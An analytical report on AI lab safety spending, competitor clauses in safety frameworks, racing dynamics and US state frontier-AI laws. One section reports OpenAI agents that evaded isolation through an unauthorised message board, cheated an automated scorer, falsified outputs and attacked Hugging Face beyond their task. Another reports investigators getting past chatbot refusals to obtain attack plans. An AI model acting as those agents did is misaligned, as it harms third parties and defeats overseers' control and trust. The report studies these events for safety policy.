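AISI's comparison of developers comes closest to isolating safeguards, because its experts attacked frontier models with the same kind of request and recorded how long they took. Some recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours. Safeguards therefore differ greatly between labs, but AISI doesn't name the developers, so outsiders cannot check whether those with the weakest safeguards were small or spent less on safety.

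In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four of the most widely used AI platforms: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini (GAO, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, 2026). Investigators randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios, an attack with an explosive device or an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms initially responded with safeguards such as refusals or account suspensions, but the investigators got around them, and each platform produced a feasible attack plan in less than 12 hours (see also Gliha and Freeman, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, 2026).

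Three of these four platforms come from the companies with the highest scores in the Future of Life Institute's index, so high scores and large budgets did not prevent this kind of misuse. However, some platforms may have been much harder to misuse than others, as one may have taken 20 minutes and another 11 hours. GAO tested each platform on only one scenario and replaced the names with letters, so nobody can use the results to rank them. GAO also did not test biological misuse, where AISI has found some of the strongest defences.

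The most consistent finding across these tests is that safety effort affects how long it takes to misuse a model and who is able to do it. There is much less evidence that the leading labs' additional spending stops a determined expert.

### Grok's sexualised images

The clearest case in which missing safeguards seem to have caused harm involves Grok's image tools, which Rankin (2026) covers in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, an Associated Press report. According to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, Grok offered image generation and editing to all users in December 2025. By January, it was clear that people could use the tools to make realistic sexualised images of real people without their consent, and researchers warned that some images appeared to show children. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. The company then limited the tools to paying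 customers, which Virginia says did not stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable".

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, its AI division (now called SpaceX Super Intelligence) and the social network X on November 23, 2026. Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards to attract users, then misled the public about the changes they made in January. It also says most major AI developers had designed their products to prevent such images. The company replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police.

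New Mexico sued Musk, xAI and SpaceX at the start of December (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). Virginia, Oregon and eight other states had already taken legal action against AI platforms over child safety, according to a news agency report in The Express Tribune, *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026), whose headline omits the "New".

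The states' claims remain allegations, and Rankin notes that the Virginia and Oregon suits draw heavily on journalists' reporting. But the company does not deny that people misused the tool, and the images led to government action in several countries. If Virginia is right that competitors already had the relevant safeguards, the company could have avoided much of the harm with existing methods. Since SpaceX had plenty of money, the main problem would then be how its leaders chose to spend it. The harm also grew with the number of users, so the case is weak evidence about catastrophes that could start with one user.

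### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI ranks second in both major assessments of safety practices, yet it had one of the most serious known failures to contain AI agents when its agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's August 2026 report (Wijk et al.) explains how the attack happened.

On July 8, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat. One of them set up an unauthorised message board that other agents could find. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

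*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the same findings, reports that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on any task. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got their answers. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Some took part even though they had acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. More than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators examined contained deliberately falsified outputs, though all the examples they saw were small tests.

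Despite its large safety budget, OpenAI did not have enough control over what its agents were doing. It did not know at the time that they were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Greenblatt adds that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, as OpenAI later disclosed.

The METR report cannot show whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack by spending more, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards from the investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some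 decisions about the text. They also relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the transcripts, and they describe these systems as often unreliable.

SpaceX allegedly left out precautions that its competitors already used. OpenAI had taken precautions to isolate its agents, but the agents found ways around them. The Grok images harmed many identifiable people, but the Hugging Face attack is a more serious warning of what could happen if more capable agents escaped control. That warning came from OpenAI, which has the better safety record on paper.

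### More incidents do not mean weaker safety

It would be a mistake to conclude from the break-in that OpenAI is less careful than labs with no such incident on record. The number of incidents the public hears about depends on how often a lab uses its models in risky ways, how likely each use is to go wrong, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the problem. If these are *n*, *h* and *d*, the expected number of reported incidents is

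*I* = *n* × *h* × *d*

Suppose a leading lab runs 10,000 risky experiments, 0.1% of them go wrong, and it reports 80% of the failures. It will report eight incidents. A smaller lab runs 500 experiments, 1% go wrong, and the public learns about 10% of those failures. The expected number of reported incidents is 0.5. The leading lab appears to have 16 times as many problems, although each of its experiments is only a tenth as likely to fail. (These figures are invented too.)

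Leading labs receive much more scrutiny than smaller ones. AISI has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on tests that found dozens of weaknesses in their defences against biological misuse. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar cases of agents escaping their restrictions to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. A lab that nobody inspects and that publishes little would have a much shorter list of known problems.

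More capable models can also create dangers that weaker ones cannot. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. OpenAI writes in its technical report that persistence is useful but can make misaligned behaviour worse. AISI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted such an attack during an AISI test, and the incident involved real people and organisations. If these abilities grow faster than a lab's safeguards improve, its models could become more dangerous even as it spends more on safety.

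Greater scrutiny and more capable models don't excuse the leading labs, because an attack by 700 agents is dangerous however it came to light, and a lab that trains the most capable models arguably needs the best controls. But the lack of a similar report about DeepSeek, Mistral or SpaceX is only weak evidence that they control their agents better, especially if nobody outside those companies has looked.

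### A comparison that could settle the question

A fair test would compare models of similar capability from labs that spend different amounts on safety. The same outside team would attack the version of each model that customers get, with all of its filters, without knowing which lab made it. The team would record how long it took to find a universal jailbreak for each kind of dangerous request. For open-weight models, it would also test what a skilled person could do after removing the safeguards.

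Misuse tests would not be enough, because the Hugging Face incident began inside the lab. The team would also need to give each developer's agents the same long tasks, some of them impossible, in the same isolated environment, and count how often the agents tried to break the rules. It would need to check each lab's monitoring separately, because a lab that produces a well-behaved model might still fail to notice a misbehaving one.

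Such a test would need roughly 2,300 runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that breaks the rules in 1% of runs and one that does so in 2%, at the usual level of statistical significance. GAO ran only one scenario per platform, so it could not have detected a difference that small.

The labs would also have to disclose, at least to the testers, how many people and how much computing power and time they devoted to each kind of safety work. Without those figures, the testers couldn't tell whether a poor result came from low spending or bad methods. Even with them, other differences between labs could affect the results, since a lab that spends more may also, for example, have more talented researchers.

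Comparing two models from the same lab would avoid some of these problems. SpaceX added new safeguards to Grok 4.7, so outside testers could attack Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 in the same way, and SpaceX could tell them what the improvements cost. If a modest sum made the newer model much harder to misuse, critics would have good evidence that SpaceX had neglected a cheap precaution. If SpaceX spent a lot for a small improvement, the case for judging labs by their spending would be weaker.

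## Does one less careful lab make the others less careful?

A careless lab can add risk without causing a disaster itself if other labs cut precautions to keep up with it. This indirect effect could be larger than the direct one. In the earlier invented example, four labs each had a 1% annual chance of causing a disaster, and a fifth lab with a 5% chance raised the total from 3.9% to 8.7%. If competition from the fifth lab also doubled the other four labs' risk to 2% each, the total would be 12.4%. If it pushed them above about 2.3% each, the increase in their risk would add more to the total than the fifth lab does directly. If the fifth lab's risk were only 0.5%, the indirect effect would be larger than the direct one if the other four labs' risk rose by one-eighth.

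The evidence that one less careful lab makes the others less careful comes from a theoretical model, the labs' written policies and a few recent occasions when labs had to decide whether to slow down.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works safely with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

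A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability *µ* measures how much ability matters compared with taking risks. When *µ* is small, a weak team can easily overtake a stronger one by taking more risk.

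Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose the same level of safety, *s*, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*. Winning is worth *s* more than losing, so the team gains *εs*. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now *ε* more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses *ε*/2. Each team therefore benefits from cutting safety until *s* falls to 1/2, at which point the winner has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. For *n* teams, the same reasoning gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*), with a maximum of 1.

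If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and the same values as before, each team's safety level is half its capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so its safety level averages 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 2/3.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's choice of safety level depends on the capability gap between the top two teams, which the paper calls *Δ*. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9 and the runner-up's is 0.6. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, its score is 0.6. The runner-up could match that only by taking no precautions, and it would gain nothing by doing so. The leader can therefore stop at 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if the gap is at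 least as large as *e*.

The paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster when *µ* is 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. For example, if the relative importance of capability (*µ*) is 6 and enmity (*e*) is 0.5, the risk is 2.1% with two teams but only 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to beat four opponents than one.

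Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The information in their model concerns how capable the teams are, not how careful, so the finding doesn't mean that labs should keep their safety work secret.

### Adding a careless team

All the teams in the model are equally keen to avoid a disaster. Suppose instead that a careless runner-up takes no precautions whatever the leader does. The leader's capability is still 0.9 and the runner-up's 0.6, everyone knows this, and enmity is 0.5. Against an ordinary rival, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.6, so the risk of disaster would be 40%. If it chose the same level against the careless rival, it would lose the race by 0.6 to 0.3, and a disaster would be certain. The leader's best option is to cut its safety to just under 0.3, win narrowly and accept a risk of about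 70%.

The careless team has raised the risk from 40% to 70% without building anything. But once it is in the race, the leader makes the world safer by taking fewer precautions, because the alternative is certain disaster. Leading labs use a similar argument to explain why they will not promise to stop if others continue.

The argument depends heavily on assuming only one winner. In the model, the team that finishes second gets no benefit from its own work and can do no harm. Real labs release one model after another, and a lab that falls behind can keep its customers and catch up later, so it has less reason to gamble. A lab in second place could also cause a disaster, so beating it improves safety much less, and the leader may just add a second source of danger.

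The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. Some clearly do, but others may help a lab compete. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring of models in training and testing needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A competitor that skipped this monitoring could run about 20% more of that work on the same chips. On the other hand, Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers, business partners and talented staff. If this "trust premium" is large enough, a careless rival gives other labs a chance to stand out by being careful.

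### Competitor clauses

Competitor clauses have become common in safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the thirteen organisations with frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had included the idea in its first framework.

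| Framework | How competitors' conduct could affect the company's precautions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. |
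| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer built or released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It dropped the general condition but could still reduce security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. |
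| Anthropic, February 2026 | It would adopt its most ambitious safeguards only if it had a clear lead or its competitors had strong safeguards too. |

OpenAI's clause has the most detailed conditions. The company must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to show that it has. But the clause sets no minimum for how much more protective, so if the other developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective, though it might then fail the condition about overall risk.

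OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise this framework, but was still using it on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave its Astra model the framework's highest danger rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal requirements, supplements the older framework.

Meta's version is less explicit but could have a larger effect. Meta treats a model's risk as critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Once any lab has released a model that makes an attack possible, no later Meta model, however dangerous, can count as a critical risk for that attack.

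None of these provisions depends on the competitor's size. OpenAI's provision refers to "another frontier AI model developer", which could be a company with a hundredth of OpenAI's revenue.

### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had implied that the company would pause if it couldn't keep the risk acceptably low. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the new version removed this commitment and lowered the starting standard for future safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with a high standard and could lower it if competitors did less. It now starts with a lower standard and will raise it if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. The new version did not weaken any safeguards already in place.

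The reversal matters most when Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are. Previously, it had to believe that a competitor was careless before it could lower its standard. Now it doesn't have to raise its standard unless it has strong evidence that its competitors are careful.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) describes three situations in which competitors affect what the company will do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

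If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If competitors have such models, or will soon, and there is strong evidence that all of them can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. If any competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay development or release.

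A single smaller lab could release Anthropic from both of its promises to delay. If the lab were about to build a highly capable model, Anthropic would no longer have the clear lead that one promise depends on. If the lab also couldn't show that its model was safe, the other promise would lapse too, because it applies only if all competitors have strong safety measures. The lab could instead lead Anthropic to take better precautions by inventing a cheap, effective safeguard, but Anthropic has promised less in that case.

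Anthropic would still have some obligations if both promises lapsed. It has promised to keep at least its current protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever competitors do, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover. If it relies heavily on competitors' risks to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the decision. Anthropic must also publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

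Anthropic justifies the new policy as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace, and a careful company that fell behind could no longer contribute much to safety research. The first point is the same as in the careless-team example. The second also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, since its revenue depends on staying near the frontier.

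Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition for the change. It said that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that some of the strictest precautions might be impossible for one company to achieve. A report by the research organisation RAND, for instance, had concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

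Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended it in a personal capacity. He argues that nobody knows enough to choose binding commitments years in advance, so a company may commit to a burdensome rule that does little good. He also argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement, because staff had a reason to conclude that a model was safe if admitting it was dangerous would force the company to stop. Karnofsky also believes that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning. If he is right, a pause would let these companies gain ground without causing a general slowdown.

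Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They think admitting the limits of a commitment is better than keeping one the company wouldn't honour, and they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also value its new risk reports, which cover some models that only its staff use. But they note that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more.

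Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was much harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. Some employees had told outsiders that the policy bound the company, and Anthropic benefited from that impression when it recruited staff who cared about safety. Mowshowitz expects the broken promises to make future agreements between labs harder, because competitors have less reason to trust each other. He also expects other companies to become less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

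Mowshowitz also objects to judging a company's safety against its rivals, because a model as safe as the least responsible major competitor's may still be extremely dangerous. Anthropic's promise goes somewhat further than matching that competitor, since it will keep its current protections even if competitors have none, and Mowshowitz expects it to do better than the worst of its rivals. His criticism applies best to highly capable models, where one careless competitor is enough to cancel Anthropic's promises to delay.

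### How one defector could lower the standard

Williams and colleagues warn that competitor clauses effectively let the least responsible developer set the industry's standard. One "defector" could lead several companies to lower their safeguards at about the same time. Each might point to the same careless rival and sincerely conclude that its own decision added little risk.

The process could also start by mistake. Before using such a clause, a company has to establish that a competitor's model is dangerously capable and that its safeguards are weak. Both are hard to judge from outside. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold. Competitors may exaggerate their models' abilities in public and keep some of their safeguards secret. A company that believes the exaggeration and misses the safeguards will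 overestimate how reckless its rival is.

Small errors of this kind could accumulate. Suppose two labs have equally strong safeguards, which score 100, but each underestimates the other's by 10%. The first lab sees its rival at 90 and lowers its own safeguards to match. The second lab now sees the first at 81 and lowers its safeguards to 81. After seven such steps, one of the labs is at 48, although neither ever intended to be less careful than the other. (OpenAI's clause should prevent this exact spiral, because it requires rigorous confirmation and safeguards stronger than the competitor's.)

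Companies also have reasons not to lower their safeguards. Williams and colleagues suggest that doing so could damage public trust and increase a company's legal liability. A company that removed its protection against a danger would struggle to argue in court that the danger was unforeseeable.

### What the leading labs have done

Written promises have become weaker. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute is not a neutral judge, but the changes to Anthropic's policy, at least, are public.

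These are the four highest-scoring companies in the index, so the labs that scored best for safety have been moving towards weaker promises. It is much less clear that smaller, less careful labs caused this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", but he didn't say which competitors, so the leading labs may have been reacting mainly to each other. Anthropic also writes in its July 2026 policy that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause and careless ones take over, "has not yet arisen". It changed its policy because it expected such a competitor.

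No company appears to have formally invoked its competitor clause. OpenAI would have to announce publicly that it had done so, and its announcements about Astra describe stronger safeguards. It arguably could have used the weak safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an excuse to relax its own protections against hacking, even though Z.ai's revenue is tiny compared with OpenAI's.

The lack of formal announcements is only limited reassurance, because a company can get the same result by rewriting its policy. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with one under which its strictest safeguards no longer apply by default, without invoking the clause in the old one. A lab could also shorten its testing by a few weeks without changing any document, and outsiders would probably never know.

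### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence that a lab will sometimes slow down despite competition. On August 18 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra had critical hacking abilities, and said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays".

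OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, was not slowing down. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it wouldn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. If the labs were simply racing each other, that should have made OpenAI less willing to stop.

OpenAI then stopped more completely, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, as it disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a later policy proposal from the company, says that OpenAI described the pause as a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI has reason to emphasise this disadvantage, since it makes the decision look more responsible,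 but a company racing to release better models surely loses something by stopping work on them.

The September pause lasted 12 days, about an eighth of the 93-day gap between the best closed models and the leading open-weight model in early December, so most smaller labs did not have time to catch up. A six-month pause would be a much better test.

OpenAI also had unusual reasons to stop. Its agents had recently attacked another company, and several senior safety staff had left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would leave without a pause, and that how long such efforts last would depend partly on market pressure. OpenAI may also have been thinking about competitors. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility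 of a joint pause with rival labs at a staff meeting shortly before September 11. OpenAI went ahead with its own pause on September 20 without a joint one.

The pauses are evidence against the claim that a lab can never slow down while a less careful rival continues. They are compatible with the weaker claim that competition keeps pauses short.

### How close a smaller lab has to be

In the race model with public information, a team affects the leader only if it is in second place and close enough to catch up. If the gap between them is at least *e*, the leader chooses complete safety. A careless team in third place or below has no effect unless its willingness to take risks gives it a chance of winning.

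A lab's lead also limits how long it can spend on safety. A lab that is three months ahead can spend up to three months making a model safe before a competitor catches up, but only one month if a careless lab is one month behind. Skipping precautions also makes a smaller lab a closer competitor than its research alone would. Suppose a leading lab tests each finished model for two months and a smaller lab does no testing. If the smaller lab finishes an equally good model two months after the leader, both models go on sale on the same day. If it finishes six months after, the leader can complete its tests and still be ahead for four months.

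Competitor clauses can apply to labs that are further behind. OpenAI's clause refers to fixed levels of dangerous capability, not to a competitor's rank, so a lab that reaches one of those levels a year after OpenAI could still give OpenAI grounds to relax its safeguards. Because the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling, more small labs will probably reach those levels each year.

A lab could also put pressure on others by taking their customers, even if its models are not the best. Customers may prefer a model that is cheaper because the lab doesn't pay for monitoring, or one that rarely refuses a request. But the leaders did not seem short of customers in 2026. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position loses little in the short term if weaker safeguards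 help a small competitor attract some users.

A careless lab can also be a warning to the others. The bans and lawsuits over Grok's sexualised images showed other developers that they might face the same if they removed similar protections to attract users.

Leading labs probably influence smaller ones more easily than smaller ones influence them. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its first one in 2023. Williams and Freund note that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's, so they worry that others will copy version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework. There is no comparable example of a small lab's low standards spreading through the industry.

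SpaceX's AI division is the most likely exception among the labs with failing grades, because its models are closest to the leaders' and it has the money to close the gap. If it were about to build a highly capable model and couldn't show the model was safe, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply. DeepSeek and Mistral would have the same effect only if they caught up first.

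## What do current laws ask of smaller frontier labs?

As of December 2026, smaller frontier labs have much lighter legal duties than large ones in the United States, but nearly the same duties in the European Union. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that reserve most of their requirements for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold. The White House has a voluntary safety agreement with six large companies, but it does not cover smaller labs.

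### California's two tiers

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". That compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is also a "large frontier developer".

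Every frontier developer has four main duties, whatever its revenue. When it releases a new model, it must publish a short report with facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also not retaliate against safety staff who warn the authorities about such a risk.

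None of this requires a smaller lab to test its model for dangerous capabilities or give it any safeguards. Most of the law's obligations apply only to large developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and reduces them, protects unreleased weights, and manages the dangers of using its models in-house. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of in-house use. But SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for the framework, so even a large developer chooses its own danger thresholds.

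SB 53's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers. A smaller lab that fails to report a deadly incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. The state could still sue the lab under other laws, and employees can sue any frontier developer that retaliates against them.

A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A foreign government could therefore steal a smaller lab's most dangerous model without the lab having to tell California.

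SB 53 also contains a version of the marginal risk argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This sets a pre-AI baseline, so a lab can argue that the same information is in a textbook, but not that a competitor's chatbot would also provide it. New York and Illinois copied this wording.

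### Whose revenue counts

The revenue of a lab's affiliates counts towards the $500 million. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. SpaceX's AI division could not qualify as small even if Grok earned nothing, because all of SpaceX's revenue counts. A minority investor without control is not an affiliate, so a start-up can raise billions of dollars from rich companies and stay in the lower tier.

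Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a fast-growing lab becomes a large developer only after a delay. A lab with revenue of $50 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028 would have only the lighter duties throughout 2028 and would become a large developer on January 1, 2029. A lab that sells nothing never becomes one unless an affiliate has enough revenue.

### How the thresholds changed

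SB 53 became less demanding in several ways as legislators revised it. An earlier draft analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have required audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. The final law is stricter in one respect, because it sets a lower threshold for catastrophic risk than the draft's 100 deaths or serious injuries. Later amendments listed by the California Legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of critical incident to those that actually cause harm. Another amendment made summaries of in-house risk assessments confidential.

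New York's original bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Because the $100 million threshold was based on training cost rather than revenue, a start-up with rich investors and few customers could have exceeded it. New York later adopted California's thresholds.

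In its findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature stated that the state should track the most advanced AI systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

The law also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions each year and recommend whether to update them, so that "large frontier developer" continues to mean a well-resourced one. The first review is due by January 1, 2027. The department can recommend a measure other than revenue, but only the legislature can change the law.

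### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it into line with SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same two tiers as SB 53 and also counts affiliates' revenue.

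New York gives all frontier developers, including the smaller ones, 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which is a shorter deadline than California's. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, disclose their main owners and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can consider further reporting requirements, and the act doesn't limit this power to large developers, so smaller labs' duties could grow without a new law.

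Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 7, 2026, and most of it takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a pre-signing version of the bill, again sets thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million, and counts affiliates.

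Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit for large developers, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and write a report, and the developer must publish a version of it within 30 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the other two states don't require audits. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it faithfully.

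The table shows which developers have each duty. "All" means every developer that trains above 10^26 FLOP, and "large" means those that also exceed $500 million in revenue.

| Duty | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model | All | All | All |
| Report critical safety incidents | All, within 15 days | All, within 72 hours | All, within 72 hours |
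| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All | All | All |
| Protect whistleblowers | All | None | All |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large | Large | Large, from 2028 |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | Large | Large | Large |
| Send the state summaries of risks from in-house use | Large | Large | Large |
| Register with the state and pay a fee | None | Large | Large |
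| Hire an independent auditor each year | None | None | Large, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for the main violations | Large: $1 million | Large: $1 million, then $3 million | Large: $1 million, then $3 million |

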